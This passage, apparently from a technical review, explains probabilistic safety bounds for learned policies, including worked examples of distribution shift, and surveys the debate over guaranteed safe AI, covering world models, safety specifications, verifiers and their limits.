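Here δ is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. The KL divergence measures how much the adjustment changed the distribution. Good demonstrations help tighten the guarantee because P₀ then needs less adjustment. For example, suppose the policies break the specification in 5% of runs across 500 environments, the divergence is 10 nats and δ is 0.01. The bound is 18.6%. With 5,000 environments and the other numbers unchanged, it falls to 9.4%.

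The bound assumes the new environments come from the same distribution as the N environments. If the two distributions differ by η in total variation, the violation probability can be up to η higher. Suppose the 500 environments all had dry roads, and 10% of later runs take place on ice. The guarantee doesn't cover the runs on ice, which could all violate the specification, so the bound rises from 18.6% to 0.9 · 18.6% + 10% = 26.7%.

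A guarantee based on errors measured on the expert's recordings would not cover the unfamiliar states that an imitator's mistakes lead to. Ren and colleagues avoid this problem by running the learned policies in the N environments.

Suilen and colleagues write that such guarantees "lose all meaning" when the underlying probabilities change. Their own method can adapt to changes because it gives up the formal statistical guarantee. It widens a range when new data contradict it and limits how much weight old data can have. In one test, they swapped the effects of two actions partway through learning, and only their method found the best policy both before and after the change.

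### The debate about guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes similar guarantees for AI systems in general. Such a system would need a world model, which describes how it affects its surroundings, and a safety specification. A verifier would produce a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. CEGAL has the same three components on a small scale: an MDP, a PCTL formula and a model checker.

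Rare disasters are much of the reason to want a proof. A designer would need about three million clean runs under realistic conditions to show by testing that the probability of a disaster is below one in a million per run. A proof can also cover conditions that nobody has tested. Dalrymple and colleagues say the world model should include every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more possibilities than can really occur. The guarantee can then hold even if the model is incomplete and wrong about many details.

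Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the most serious threats from AI involve physical and social systems that are too complex to model and measure in enough detail. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research area but acknowledges that the necessary world models "remain challenging to construct". The bound on model error supports this concern, because over a million steps a δ of one in a million can change the probability of a violation by as much as 63 percentage points.

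Specifications can also omit hazards. Zhou and Li's rule failed to exclude a falling pole in a task with only a few variables, and harm to people is much harder to define. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a system to use several specifications, or a probability distribution over them. This helps if the designer is unsure which of several rules is right, but not if all of them omit the same hazard.

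One reply is to verify only the parts of a system that people can express precisely. The Singapore report suggests extracting some of what a neural network has learned and turning it into verified code, much as VIPER extracts a decision tree. It notes that a physicist could write a program to steer a rocket, but not one to do the image processing people use to recognise their mothers. The proof would therefore probably not cover perception.

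*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents can learn world models a verifier can analyse, and refine them as they act. It cites work that measured a learned model's error. Such a measurement answers the objection only if the measured error holds in every state the policy may reach. An average over past data may hide large errors in rare states, just as a low average imitation error hid the cart's large errors near the edge of its platform. Manganaris and colleagues expect verification to reach larger robot policies partly by accepting weaker, probabilistic guarantees.

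More data cannot fully solve the problem of modelling other people. If a traffic model allows drivers to do anything physically possible, including swerving into the car at the last moment, no policy is safe. Any safety guarantee therefore has to assume that drivers never behave that way.
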